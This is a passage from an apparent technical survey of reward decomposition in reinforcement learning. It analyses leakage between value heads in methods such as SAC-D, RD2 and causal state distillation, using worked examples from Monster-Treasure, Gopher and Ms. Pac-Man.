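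Their first attempt did markedly worse than ordinary SAC, for two reasons. One was how it combined the estimates from SAC's two critics. Value estimates tend to be too high, so SAC trains on the lower of the two. The first attempt took the lower estimate for each component separately, which can make the total lower than either critic's. Suppose one critic predicts 6 for progress and −4 for collisions, a total of 2, and the other predicts 4 and −1, a total of 3. Taking the lower value for each component gives 4 and −4, a total of 0. SAC-D instead takes all its values from whichever critic has the lower total.

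The other reason was the shared trunk, where the heads' gradients can point in opposing directions or differ greatly in size. The clearest case was Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. It rarely fell badly enough to end an episode, but when it did, the future rewards for every component stopped at once, and these rare examples produced very large errors that destabilised training. SAC was probably less affected because a positive progress value and a negative motor cost partly cancel in the total. In a version of Ant where episodes never ended early, SAC-D performed much closer to SAC.

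The remedy was conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, developed for networks that learn several tasks. Let g_i be the gradient of head i's error and g_0 the average of these gradients. Ordinary training moves the weights against g_0. CAGrad moves them against a nearby vector d, which it picks so that the head that benefits least benefits as much as possible:

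maximise over d the smallest g_i · d, subject to ‖d − g_0‖ ≤ c ‖g_0‖.

The dot product g_i · d is the rate at which head i's error falls. The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how far d can differ from the average, and c = 0 gives ordinary gradient descent.

If a trunk has two weights, and the progress head's gradient is (6, 0) and the collision head's is (−2, 2), the average gradient is (2, 1). Following it reduces the progress error at a rate of 12 but increases the collision error at a rate of 2. With c = 0.5, the value MacGlashan and colleagues used, CAGrad gives d = (1.21, 1.79) instead. The progress error then falls more slowly, at a rate of 7.3, but the collision error also falls, at a rate of 1.2.

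Across eight simulated control tasks, SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC overall, with a wider spread of results. It recovered the performance lost on Ant and did significantly better than SAC on the walker's obstacle course. During training, it tended to give the smallest weights to the heads with the largest errors, which fits the explanation for Ant. It also slowed training. On the obstacle course, SAC ran 174 steps per second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad only 26.

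Gradient conflict and semantic leakage are different faults, and fixing one does not necessarily fix the other. In the two-head example with a narrow trunk, both heads output 0.5(x1 + x2), the best fit that a single feature allows. The average gradient is zero there, so CAGrad's permitted region shrinks to a point and its update d is also zero. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad settles at points where the average gradient is zero. The leaking solution is one of these points, so its cross-talk stays at 0.5. In the noisy-meter case, the encoders share no weights, so their gradients cannot conflict, but the energy head still has a cross-talk of 0.33. Conversely, two heads can have conflicting gradients in a wide trunk early in training and both end up exact.

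CAGrad might reduce leakage indirectly, by speeding up the training of a head that would otherwise stay half-trained. Benchmark scores can't show whether it does, because they measure only the total return. Using critics with no shared layers removes the gradient conflict.

### Explanation charts, and a reason that reverses

Juozapaitis and colleagues turned value heads into explanations of single decisions. To explain why an agent prefers action a to action b, their reward-difference explanation subtracts the forecasts component by component:

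Δ_k = Q_k(s, a) − Q_k(s, b).

Each difference is shown as a bar, which is positive if it is a reason for action a and negative if it is a reason against it. Together, the bars add up to the agent's overall preference. A chart with many components gets crowded, so a minimal sufficient explanation shows fewer bars. Its positive part is the smallest set of positive bars whose sum exceeds the combined size of all the negative ones.

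Suppose the hospital robot chooses a detour instead of a crowded corridor, and its three value heads should output the true values below. In the last row, 80% of each collision value has moved into the energy head.

| | Progress | Collision | Energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour, true value | 6 | −1 | −4 | 1 |
| Corridor, true value | 7 | −5 | −2 | 0 |
| True difference | −1 | +4 | −2 | +1 |
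| Difference with leaking heads | −1 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +1 |

With accurate heads, the collision bar alone (+4) outweighs the two negative bars (3 in total), so the explanation is that the robot took the detour to avoid people, even though it used more time and charge. With leaking heads, the only negative bar is progress (1), and the energy bar alone (+1.2) outweighs it. The chart therefore makes the detour look like a way to save energy, when it actually uses more.

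A smaller leak does less harm. The energy bar changes sign once more than half of the collision value has moved, and energy replaces collisions as the stated reason once more than three quarters has moved. The effect depends on how the leaked amount differs between the two actions. A leak that adds the same amount to both cancels in the subtraction, however large it is.

The same leak can reverse the decision when the weights change. With the energy weight at zero, as for the robot on mains power, the detour scores −1 + 4 = 3 points higher than the crowded corridor under accurate heads, but 0.2 points lower under the leaking heads.

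In charts explaining the actions of a trained Lunar Lander agent, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the reasons given near the landing pad were mostly the velocity and distance terms, which designers add to guide learning, and hardly ever the crash penalty. Leakage between the heads could also produce such charts. MacGlashan and colleagues provide some independent support for Juozapaitis and colleagues' reading. They measured each component's influence in the same game by how much the direction in which the policy would adjust its action changes when that component is left out. Position, angle and velocity kept a large influence throughout training. But this measure also relies on the heads, so any leakage between them would affect it too.

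A more direct check is to compare each head's forecasts with the rewards that follow. MacGlashan and colleagues plotted this comparison for Lunar Lander and found that most heads matched well. An engineer could send the hospital robot down each route many times, let it follow its usual policy afterwards, and add up the discounted energy penalties from each run. The leaking head forecasts −4.8 for the detour and −6 for the corridor, but the recorded averages would be near −4 and −2, reversing the order of the two routes.

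## Independence penalties in the Monster-Treasure grid world

An engineer can compare a head's predictions with the rewards that follow only if each reward component is recorded separately. Many environments report only the total reward, which can be split into components in countless ways. An independence penalty narrows the choice by favouring components that are largely unrelated. The earliest methods measure independence through behaviour, while RD2, a later method, measures it through the features each head uses.

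### Parts that an agent can pursue separately

Grimm and Singh treat each part of the reward as a resource, and prefer splits in which an agent collecting one resource does not pick up the others on the way. Let U_i(π_j) be the discounted sum of part i that an agent collects while following π_j, the best policy for part j. In its unweighted form, their objective is

J = Σ_i U_i(π_i) − Σ_{i≠j} U_i(π_j),

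averaged over starting states. Training maximises J, so every part should be worth pursuing and hard to get by accident.

Suppose two corners of a grid each hold a reward. A policy that heads for one corner collects 1.0 there and 0.1 from the other by accident, and a policy that pursues both collects a total of 1.4. If each corner's reward is its own part, J = 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. If each part is half of the total reward, the two policies are identical and each collects 0.7 of each part, so J = 1.4 − 1.4 = 0. If one part holds all the reward, the policy for the empty part has no reward to maximize. Suppose it wanders and collects 0.3 from the full part. Then J = 1.4 − 0.3 = 1.1, which is worse than separating the corners but far better than halving the total.

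Training can get stuck at such a halfway score. Grimm and Singh used a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in every corner, and in a successful run four parts took one corner each. In one failed run a single part took all four corners, and in another one part took three corners and a second part took the fourth. If a part becomes empty early, its policy has nothing to learn from and never finds the rewards that could fill the part again. Putting the most weight on whichever part currently had the lowest value made these collapses much rarer. For their main experiments, Grimm and Singh also trained four networks and kept the one with the highest J, a sensible precaution because the collapsed runs scored visibly lower.

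On three Atari games, the method assigned nearly every reward to a single part. The average scores ran from 0.94 to 0.995, where 0 means an even split and 1 means that one part takes the whole reward. But the parts mostly corresponded to regions of the screen. For the hospital robot, rewards in the east wing and rewards in the west wing are much easier to pursue separately than progress and energy use, so this objective would probably split the reward by wing, leaving every concern mixed together in each head.

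The scheme also handles penalties badly. The best policy for a pure collision penalty avoids all collisions and collects 0, the same as any policy collects from a part that is zero everywhere. The network also divides each state's reward into positive shares that add up to 1, so every part is zero wherever the total is zero. If a step earned 2 for progress and lost 2 for a collision, both parts would be zero.

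The objective also requires several runs from the same starting state, which is possible in a simulator but mostly not in a hospital. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019) removed that requirement in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*. Their network predicts a distribution of returns for each part of the reward, then combines these into a distribution for the total as if the parts were independent. They acknowledge that the parts usually aren't independent, but a version that modelled the dependence performed worse.

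Their penalty compares the predicted distributions of the total return after part i's best action and after part j's best action. It uses a term of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and training increases this term. Two parts that always have the same best action therefore score badly.

Heads can satisfy this penalty while leaking heavily. Suppose action A brings 10 points for sharks and none for divers, and action B does the reverse. If 30% of each component has moved into the other head, the shark head predicts 7 for A and 3 for B, and the diver head predicts 3 for A and 7 for B. Each head still prefers the same action as a clean head would, so the penalty is unchanged as long as the predicted distribution of the total is unchanged.

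The sharks and divers come from Seaquest, an Atari game about a submarine. One learned part dominated near the surface, where the submarine delivers divers and refills its oxygen, and the other dominated when the submarine shot sharks. An agent that followed only the shark part soon ran out of oxygen. The parts did not separate well when Lin and colleagues only gave each one its own slice of the trunk's features, so they also multiplied the features by a learned code for each part.

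The paper's agent outscored Rainbow, a strong descendant of DQN, on the six games tested, but this is weak evidence of how well it separated the parts of the reward. One of the paper's NeurIPS 2019 reviewers asked why scores improved even with only one source of reward, where there is nothing to separate.

### Parts that need different features

*RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which has the same first author as the earlier work, moved the penalty from behaviour to inputs. It illustrates the idea with Monster-Treasure, a small grid containing an agent, a treasure and a wandering monster. The agent gets +2 for reaching the treasure and −2 for colliding with the monster, so a step on which both happen gives 0. The state consists of six numbers, the x and y coordinates of each object. The network sees the state, the agent's action and the total reward, but not its separate components.

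A clean split has a treasure head and a monster head, and neither depends on all six coordinates. The table compares it with four bad splits that fit the total reward just as well. Here f is any function of the agent's position.

| Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 1 needs | Head 2 needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | Monster | Agent, treasure | Agent, monster |
| Half the total | Half the total | Everything | Everything |
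| Total | Zero | Everything | Nothing |
| Total + f | −f | Everything | Agent |
| Monster + half of treasure | Half of treasure | Everything | Agent, treasure |

In every bad split, one head's features include all of the other's. RD2's definition of an ideal split excludes these cases and, among the remaining splits, selects the one whose heads' features have the least entropy in total. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a quantity, and a head's features are the lowest-entropy set that predicts its output as well as the full state does.

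The definition has a gap that the table doesn't show. If a function f of the agent's position is added to the treasure head and subtracted from the monster head, both heads need exactly the same features as before, because they already use the position. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish this split from the clean one. The hospital robot's energy and collision heads both need its speed, so any function of speed could move between them in the same way.

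### Mask weights in place of entropy

Entropy is slow to estimate for the features of a neural network, and a yes-or-no choice of features gives training no gradient to follow. RD2 therefore uses masks. Head i reads feature l multiplied by a learned weight m_il between 0 and 1. In the grid world these weights are the same in every state. With two heads, P_1 and P_2, and a total reward r, the losses are

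L_sum = (r − P_1 − P_2)²

L_mini = log Σ_l m_1l + log Σ_l m_2l

L_div1 = −log Σ_l max(0, m_1l − m_2l) − log Σ_l max(0, m_2l − m_1l).

The sum loss makes the heads add up to the reward, and the compactness loss L_mini shrinks the masks. The diversity loss L_div1 falls when each head gives weight to features that the other does not. It is a soft version of the rule against containment, and becomes infinite if one head gives no feature more weight than the other head does. Training minimises a weighted sum of the three losses.

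The mask penalty is only loosely related to entropy. Multiplying a continuous quantity by a constant c changes its entropy by log |c|, so a small mask weight appears to remove information, but the next layer can scale the feature back up. Lin and colleagues add up these logarithms and then replace the sum with an upper bound, the logarithm of the summed weights. A mask with 0.5 on all six coordinates hides no information, yet its penalty is log 3 = 1.10, using natural logarithms. The correct mask, with four coordinates at 1 and two at 0, has a higher penalty of log 4 = 1.39.

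Referees noticed similar problems in the NeurIPS reviews of *RD2* (2020). One pointed out that the scaling rule holds for a constant, whereas RD2 multiplies each feature by its own weight. Another objected that only an analogy with L_mini justifies L_div1.

The alternative diversity loss, L_div2, doesn't compare masks at all. A helper network tries to predict head 1's output from the features that head 2 reads, and a second helper does the reverse:

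L_div2 = −log(error in predicting P_1 from head 2's features) − log(error in predicting P_2 from head 1's features).

Each helper minimises its squared error, while the masks change to increase it. This error serves as a proxy for entropy because the entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its variance. Rewards that are usually 0 and occasionally 2 are far from normally distributed, so this proxy is also rough.

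L_div2 has the advantage of detecting shared information that L_div1 misses. If the robot measures its speed with both a wheel sensor and a laser, the energy head could use one measurement and the collision head the other. Their masks would not overlap, so L_div1 would treat the features as separate, but L_div2's helper could predict one from the other.

L_div2 also has the weakness of penalties on correlated outputs. In the two-head example with a correlation of 0.8, a helper given the true collision risk predicts energy use with an error of 0.36. L_div2 would fall if the collision head left out some of the information it needs and this error rose towards 1. The sum loss counteracts this, so the outcome depends on how the designer weights the two losses.

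### Why the masks have to overlap

The agent gets the treasure when the two are on the same square. A head that receives only the treasure's coordinates can't predict when that happens. On a grid of 16 squares, if the agent is equally likely to land on any of them, such a head can do no better than always output 2/16 = 0.125. The monster head needs the agent's position for the same reason. Masks with zero overlap would therefore leave at least one head unable to predict its component.

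RD2's penalties pull towards zero overlap all the same. With the correct masks, each head reads four coordinates, two of which the other ignores. If only the monster head keeps the agent's position, the treasure head reads two coordinates and the monster head four, and none are shared. With equal weights on the two penalties, the losses are:

| Agent's position | L_mini | L_div1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
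| Weight 1 in both heads | 2.77 | −1.39 | 1.39 |
| Weight 0.1 in the treasure head, 1 in the monster head | 2.17 | −2.03 | 0.15 |
| Monster head only | 2.08 | −2.08 | 0 |

Only the sum loss keeps the agent's position in the treasure head. The middle row shows an easy compromise, in which the network scales down the position in one head and later layers amplify it again. Lin and colleagues saw something similar, with both masks keeping the agent's coordinates but giving them much larger weights in one head than in the other. They attribute the difference to L_div1.

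They count the smaller weights as evidence that the head uses the agent's position, as long as the weights aren't zero. That seems right, but the same reasoning applies to features the head should not use. A weight of 0.1 on the monster's coordinates would still let the treasure head use them. Strictly, a mask rules out leakage from a feature only when that feature's weight is zero.

### Cross-talk in four example steps

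When Lin and colleagues trained with L_div1, each head's mask gradually converged to the right four coordinates. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reused RD2's approximations in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, but when they also trained on the total reward alone, monster coordinates remained in the treasure mask. Lin and colleagues also print the heads' outputs for four example steps, one for each combination of events.

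| Event | True treasure reward | True monster reward | Treasure head | Monster head | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.11 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| Treasure only | 2 | 0 | 1.85 | 0.13 | 1.99 |
| Collision only | 0 | −2 | −0.14 | −1.86 | −2.00 |
| Both | 2 | −2 | 1.92 | −1.84 | 0.08 |

The total reward is 0 both when nothing happens and when both events happen, but the heads' outputs differ between the two cases. Grimm and Singh's positive shares could not distinguish these cases.

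The table has enough rows to calculate cross-talk in both directions, which the paper doesn't do. Without a collision, finding the treasure raises the monster head's output from −0.15 to 0.13. This increase of 0.28, for a change of 2 in the treasure reward, is a cross-talk of 14%. With a collision, the output rises from −1.86 to −1.84, a cross-talk of 1%. A collision changes the monster reward by −2. Without the treasure, it lowers the treasure head's output from 0.11 to −0.14, a cross-talk of 12.5%. With the treasure, it raises the output from 1.85 to 1.92, a cross-talk of −3.5%.

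The two heads' errors have opposite signs in every row. A head is off by 0.13 on average, and the total by 0.03. This is the familiar pattern, on a small scale, of an amount d moving from one head to the other, which barely changes the sum loss.

These four rows are limited evidence because they are individual examples rather than averages. The agent's position and action may also differ between them, so the calculation may not isolate the effect of the other component. If the masks had fully closed, the treasure's coordinates could not reach the monster head, and the 14% would have to come from one of the monster head's permitted inputs. A function of the agent's position passing between the heads would produce this kind of error. The training curves look better, with the squared error of both heads falling towards zero. This is compatible with the four rows, since an error of 0.13 is less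 than 0.02 when squared.

The grid world is also an easy case in that its rules don't tie the monster's position to the treasure's, so the two vary separately in the training states. If the monster always stood one square to the left of the treasure, either object's coordinates would reveal the other's. The treasure head could then use the monster's coordinates and the monster head the treasure's. L_mini and L_div1 would be exactly as low as for the clean split, but the heads would fail once the monster moved away from that square.

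### Larger leaks in Atari

Atari games don't provide a list of coordinates, so RD2 has to extract its features from the screen image. Its masks cover a grid of learned image features and change from state to state, because a head that tracks a moving object needs features from different parts of the image. Lin and colleagues used L_div2 here and again trained only on the total reward.

In UpNDown, a driving game, jumping on another car earns 2 and hitting a flag earns 3. In two example frames of each event, the reward heads mostly separated the two rewards. When the agent jumped on a car, the flag head output 0.34 in one frame and 0.03 in the other, or 17% and 2% of the reward. When it hit a flag, the car head output 0.13 and 0.35, or 4% and 12%.

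The frames from Gopher look worse. In this game, the agent earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher.

| Event | Reward | Ground head | Gopher head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills a hole | 0.15 | 0.12 and 0.11 | 0.02 and 0.03 |
| Catches a gopher | 0.8 | 0.21 and 0.24 | 0.61 and 0.59 |

The ground head outputs 26% to 30% of the reward for catching a gopher. Because that reward is much larger than the one for filling a hole, the head's output is about twice as high when the agent catches a gopher as when it fills a hole. Anyone using the ground head to measure hole-filling would therefore rank the two events backwards. Lin and colleagues describe the split as accurate, and their saliency maps do show this head attending to the ground and the other to the gopher. But the maps only show where each head is sensitive to the image, not how much of the wrong reward it outputs.

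These frames, two per event, were chosen for illustration. Lin and colleagues did not report how far the heads were from the true components over a whole game, so there is no average leakage rate for RD2 in Atari. A researcher could calculate one, since the points for each event are known and could be recorded separately.

Lin and colleagues measured learning speed at length. RD2 trained value heads on the outputs of its reward heads, with the common action in their targets. Its agents started more slowly than Rainbow and the 2019 distributional method, while the reward heads were still noisy, and then learned faster than both. The curves average three runs on each game. One NeurIPS referee was sceptical of the size of the gain and of the unusual choice of four games, though the authors' reply settled the second concern. The higher scores suggest that the split is useful, but they can't show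 that the heads are free of leakage. When Lin and colleagues removed L_div2, the heads reverted to two equal halves of the reward and the advantage disappeared.

All of these experiments used two heads. Another referee asked whether the extra heads would stay empty if a network had more heads than the game had sources of reward. The losses suggest that they would not. An empty mask makes L_div1 infinite, and a head that always outputs zero makes L_div2 infinite because a helper can predict it perfectly. A third head in Monster-Treasure would therefore have to take something from the treasure head or the monster head, so the penalties would force a leak if a designer overestimated the number of reward sources.

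## Masked states in Gopher and Ms. Pac-Man

A value head trained on correct labels can still rely on the wrong part of the screen. Lu and colleagues found this in Gopher, where they trained one value head on the recorded rewards for filling holes and another on those for hitting the gopher. They then applied Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to draw a heatmap of the image regions that most affect an output. In a frame where the agent fills a hole, the hole-filling head's heatmap fell on the scoreboard.

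The scoreboard is an example of correlated training states. It shows the running total, which changes both when the agent fills a hole and when it hits the gopher. The score causes neither event, but it tracks how far the game has progressed, which can help a head forecast future points. If the hole-filling head uses the score, hitting a gopher can change its forecast even when that forecast should stay the same.

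Lu and colleagues also trained reward heads, and the heads' heatmaps fell on more relevant places, namely the ground at the far left and the farmer's body. The researchers suggest that a value head distorts cause and effect by compressing a long stretch of the future into one number. Timing may also matter, because these reward heads predict from the state before the action, when the new points are not yet on the scoreboard.

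Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found that the timing of a game's score updates can affect whether a reward network relies on the score display. They trained networks to predict Atari rewards from the frames after the action. The Seaquest network relied mostly on the score display, which changes as soon as the reward is earned. The Breakout network relied mostly on the ball, because Breakout updates its displayed score one step too late to help with the prediction. When the researchers erased the score, the Seaquest predictions became noisy and the Breakout predictions stayed the same.

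Policies can learn the same shortcut. In a Sonic the Hedgehog experiment from *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent that saw only the scoreboard and timer still reached the training target. Blacking them out during training raised the average reward on unseen levels from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

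### Four losses and two designs

Lu and colleagues' remedy, causal state distillation, gives each head a masked view of the state. A shared network turns the screen into features, and a separate mask network for each head assigns every location a weight that changes from state to state. The features that remain after mask i, written z_i, are meant to contain everything needed to predict component i and little that helps to predict another component j.

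*Sufficiency* requires z_i to contain enough information to predict its reward component. When only the total reward is known, training reduces the error in the sum of the heads' predictions, as in RD2. *Sparsity* requires z_i to contain little else. Ideally, training would maximise H(s | z_i), the uncertainty about the full state s that remains when only z_i is known. In practice, it shrinks the mask weights using RD2's logarithmic penalty plus the sum of the weights.

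*Orthogonality* means independence between the views. Its loss is the mutual information I(z_i; z_j) summed over all pairs. Lu and colleagues estimate it with RD2's entropy approximations. This loss is stricter than the stated aim, and they accept that some overlap is unavoidable.

The remaining loss targets the scoreboard. A Fourier transform splits an image into amplitudes, which give the strength of each spatial pattern, and phases, which give its position. Lu and colleagues blend in amplitudes from a frame without a score, keep the original phases, and train the shared features to stay the same. But phases carry much of an image's shape, so the digits may remain legible after the blend. Michaud and colleagues recommend removing the score from the environment, which is simpler and more reliable.

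The method has two designs, R-Mask and Q-Mask. In R-Mask, the masked features feed reward heads, which train on the total reward alone. Their predicted components are the training targets for value heads that receive the whole state. In Q-Mask, the masked features feed the value heads directly, and the environment supplies the true reward for each component. Any comparison between the two designs therefore varies both which heads receive the masked features and how much information the network gets about the components. R-Mask's reward heads also start unlabelled, so Lu and colleagues identified the gopher head by inspecting it after training.

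### Results with and without the penalties

To test the sparsity and orthogonality losses, Lu and colleagues trained "Lite" versions without them. They measured fidelity, the share of states in which the agent chooses the same action from the masked features as from the full state. Their sparsity score is roughly the share of the state that the masks let through, so a lower score means sparser masks. These are the results for R-Mask.

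| | Gopher, with both losses | Gopher, without | Ms. Pac-Man, with both losses | Ms. Pac-Man, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 84.6% | 79.9% | 65.8% | 88.2% |
| Sparsity score | 0.106 | 0.488 | 0.435 | 0.932 |
| Task return | 14.5 | 12.5 | 27.9 | 29.7 |

The losses worked better in Gopher than in Ms. Pac-Man. They cut what the masks let through to about a fifth, yet the agent's choices agreed more often with those it made from the full state. The increase in return is less certain because the reported spreads (2.0 and 0.8) overlap.

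But fidelity is a poor measure of leakage because it depends only on the sum of the value heads, which hides leakage between them. Lu and colleagues point out that a mask with every weight at 1 would score 100%. Another problem is that R-Mask's value heads train on full states but are tested on masked ones. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, object to such tests because the masked inputs come from a different distribution than the training data. A changed action may reflect unfamiliar input rather than missing information.

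The predicted rewards are more useful for testing leakage, but Lu and colleagues print them for only one Gopher frame. The gopher head outputs 0.83 for a true reward of 0.8, and the ground head outputs 0.20 for a true reward of 0.15. Both events happen in that frame, and a frame with only one of them would be more informative. In the two RD2 Gopher frames that showed only a catch, the ground head output 26% to 30% of the catch reward.

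### Pills that make ghosts edible

In Ms. Pac-Man the losses lowered fidelity by 22 points. Part of the drop is an artefact of the comparison, since the Lite masks let through 93% of the state, close to the trivial mask that scores 100%. But the rules of the game also mean that hiding features from a head lowers fidelity.

The agent earns 0.25 for a dot, 1 for an energy pill and 5 for each ghost. It can eat ghosts only for a while after it has eaten a pill. Suppose Pac-Man is about to eat a pill and could then catch two ghosts, 4 and 6 steps from now. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Lu and colleagues used, the correct ghost value is

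5 × (0.95⁴ + 0.95⁶) = 7.7.

Without the pill, the expected reward from ghosts is 0. Most of the value of eating the pill therefore comes from the ghost head, which cannot predict this reward unless its input includes the pill.

R-Mask trains its masks on immediate rewards, so the ghost mask needs to keep only Pac-Man and an edible ghost. The fidelity test applies the same mask to the ghost value head's input, which may hide the pill and lead the agent to choose another route. This would explain the low fidelity, but Lu and colleagues did not test it. They attribute the result to the number of moving characters and reward sources.

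They noticed that the ghost mask and the pill mask often looked alike, which they attribute to ghost rewards following pill rewards. They describe this as a violation of the assumption that the components add up. They seem to blame the wrong assumption, because a pill and a ghost still earn exactly 6 together. The assumption that fails is that each component has its own features. More varied data would help the hospital robot but would not help much here, because ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man are edible only after she eats a pill.

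A ghost value head that responds to pills is not leaking, but an orthogonality loss penalises this legitimate dependence as well as leakage.

The dots had a different problem. Lu and colleagues report low accuracy for the dot reward and suggest that its small size is the cause. Missing a ghost adds 25 to the squared error, while missing a dot adds 0.06, so training on the total reward does little to correct errors on dots. The difference in size also magnifies leakage. If only 5% of a ghost's reward moves into the dot head, that head outputs the reward for a whole dot when there was none.

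The same losses closed Q-Mask's masks almost completely in Ms. Pac-Man, to a sparsity score of 0.00034, but opened them in Gopher, from 0.468 to 0.782. In Ms. Pac-Man, the return also fell from 29.9 to 19.8. Lu and colleagues found Q-Mask's Gopher masks less distinct than R-Mask's. They suspect that training on task reward may lead the agent to link its rewards with changes in the displayed score, a fault that one of the losses was designed to remove.

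### An orthogonality score without a direction

The orthogonality score should be the most direct measure of leakage, but the paper is inconsistent about what a good score is. The caption of the results table describes higher scores as better, while the discussion below it treats lower scores as better. The definition in Appendix C.6 describes the score as the overlap between masks, which would make lower scores better, but the formula there gives their union. The reported scores range from −8.4 to 41.1, although neither an overlap nor a union can be negative.

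According to Appendix C.8, the Lite version's score of 32.7 in Ms. Pac-Man is a sign that its masks closely resemble each other. This is consistent with the masks letting through 93% of the state. But Q-Mask scored 27.4 in the same game with masks that let through almost nothing and so could overlap very little.

With the two losses, R-Mask's score rose from 2.8 to 9.4 in Gopher and fell from 32.7 to −8.4 in Ms. Pac-Man. Whether a higher or lower score indicates more separation, the masks became more separate in one game and less separate in the other. The scores therefore do not support a general claim that the losses keep the heads' features separate.

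### Imprecise masks with nearly clean heads

Lu and colleagues also tested the methods on Monster-Treasure, where the correct masks are known. They scored each method by how far its masks were from the correct ones, counting anything below 1 as effective. Q-Mask averaged 0.51 and R-Mask 1.91. Q-Mask had the true component rewards, which R-Mask had to infer from the total. The agents' average returns were almost the same, at 1.97 for Q-Mask and 2 for R-Mask.

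Lu and colleagues list R-Mask's predicted rewards for each move in one state, where the monster is to the agent's left and the treasure is to its right.

| Move | True treasure reward | True monster reward | Treasure head | Monster head | Predicted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 0 | 2.29 | −0.29 | 2.00 |
| Left | 0 | −2 | 0.29 | −2.19 | −1.90 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.30 | 0.02 |
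| Down | 0 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.26 | 0.02 |

The treasure head is about 0.3 too high for every move, and the monster head is too low by a similar amount. This error hardly depends on the move, so it is not cross-talk. Cross-talk, measured by comparing each event with the average of the two uneventful moves, is below 1% in both directions, compared with as much as 14% in RD2's four example steps from the same grid world. In this state at least, the heads had almost no cross-talk even though the masks were imprecise.

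The constant error could still do harm after reweighting. Suppose the error is the same in every state and a designer sets the monster head's weight to zero. The treasure head then gives a reward of 0.29 at each step. With a discount factor of 0.95, wandering forever is worth 0.29/0.05 = 5.8. Taking the treasure at once is worth only 2.29 if that ends the episode, so an agent trained on this head would avoid the treasure.

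### What heatmaps and masks leave open

A heatmap that highlights the scoreboard is a reason to suspect leakage, but it doesn't show the size or sign of the effect. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) studied an agent that plays Amidar, a game much like Pac-Man. The agent's heatmaps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers altered the score display in four ways, including freezing it and showing random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's performance by different amounts, but the heatmaps' intensity on the score stayed about the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in heatmap intensity ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

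Heatmaps can reveal a shortcut if it is strong enough. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes agents trained on screens with added pixels that revealed an expert's likely action. Heatmaps clearly distinguished these agents from agents trained with random pixels in all three games tested. But the researchers knew what they had planted. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) argue that without such knowledge, a map alone cannot establish that a policy uses a feature, and they pair their maps with tests of behaviour. For *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built exact, differentiable copies of the Atari console so that researchers can check heatmap methods against a known mechanism. Such checks could show which methods to trust, but not what a particular trained head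 has learned.

Masks are weaker evidence than they seem because, although they limit what a head receives, each feature they apply to draws on many pixels. Lu and colleagues' shared network has three convolutional layers, with windows 8, 4 and 3 units wide and strides of 4, 2 and 1. Each location in its output therefore draws on a patch of 36 × 36 pixels in an 84 × 84 image, and neighbouring patches start only 8 pixels apart. Both heads could receive information about the same gopher even if the ground mask and the gopher mask had no location in common.

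The shape of a mask can also carry information. Jethani and colleagues examined a method that trains a mask network jointly with the classifier that receives the masked image. It identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single visible pixel, because the mask network saw the whole digit and encoded its identity in the choice of pixel. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) likewise warns that such systems can be unrealistically accurate whether or not the selected features are relevant. R-Mask's masks also depend on the state and are trained jointly with the heads that use them. If a ground mask dimmed whenever the gopher appeared, it would reveal the gopher's presence even if it never exposed the gopher's pixels. A mask that is the same in every state, like the one *SLAC* applies to a robot's actions, cannot leak information this way.

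Jethani and colleagues also prove that jointly trained masks can leave out a feature whose only role is to determine which other features matter. Whether a ghost is edible could be such a feature in Ms. Pac-Man. The mask could reveal ghosts only while they are edible, and the head could then predict 5 points whenever Pac-Man touches a revealed ghost. Someone reading the mask would see the ghost but no sign that the pill mattered.

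Their solution is to train a separate predictor on randomly masked inputs, so that it never learns a code, and then give it the selected features. For Gopher, an engineer could train one to predict the gopher reward and give it the ground head's features. Accurate predictions would show that information about the gopher gets through the mask, but not that the ground head uses that information.

Editing the input tests the head directly. Michaud and colleagues did this for a reward model in a small maze. Heatmaps had suggested that the model did not use the goal's position before the move. When they erased the goal from the image, the model output nearly 1, as if the agent had reached it. The same test for Gopher would change only the scoreboard digits and record how much the hole-filling value changes.

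## Separate critics, blocked gradients and split replay buffers

Masks limit what a head can read, but much recent work on robot control instead limits what a head learns from, by giving it its own network, blocking its gradients or storing its training data separately. This work usually aims to improve control, and most of the experiments measured only control performance.

### Three critics for a walking robot with an arm

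Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking*, trained a four-legged robot to walk while its arm follows a path. The two jobs conflict, because walking favours a level body but tilting the body extends the arm's reach. The researchers sorted 21 reward terms into groups for locomotion, manipulation and foot contact, and gave each group its own critic. The critics shared no layers.

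The researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that changes the policy in small steps. PPO uses advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the critic predicted. The researchers computed advantages for each critic, normalised them (subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation), and added the three results to update a single policy. All three critics predict the rewards this shared policy will collect, so they avoid the phantom rewards of HRA's target.

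To test the design, the researchers multiplied all the locomotion rewards or all the manipulation rewards by 5 or 10. The robot learned only the task with the larger rewards when it had a single critic, but learned both tasks with three critics, regardless of the factor.

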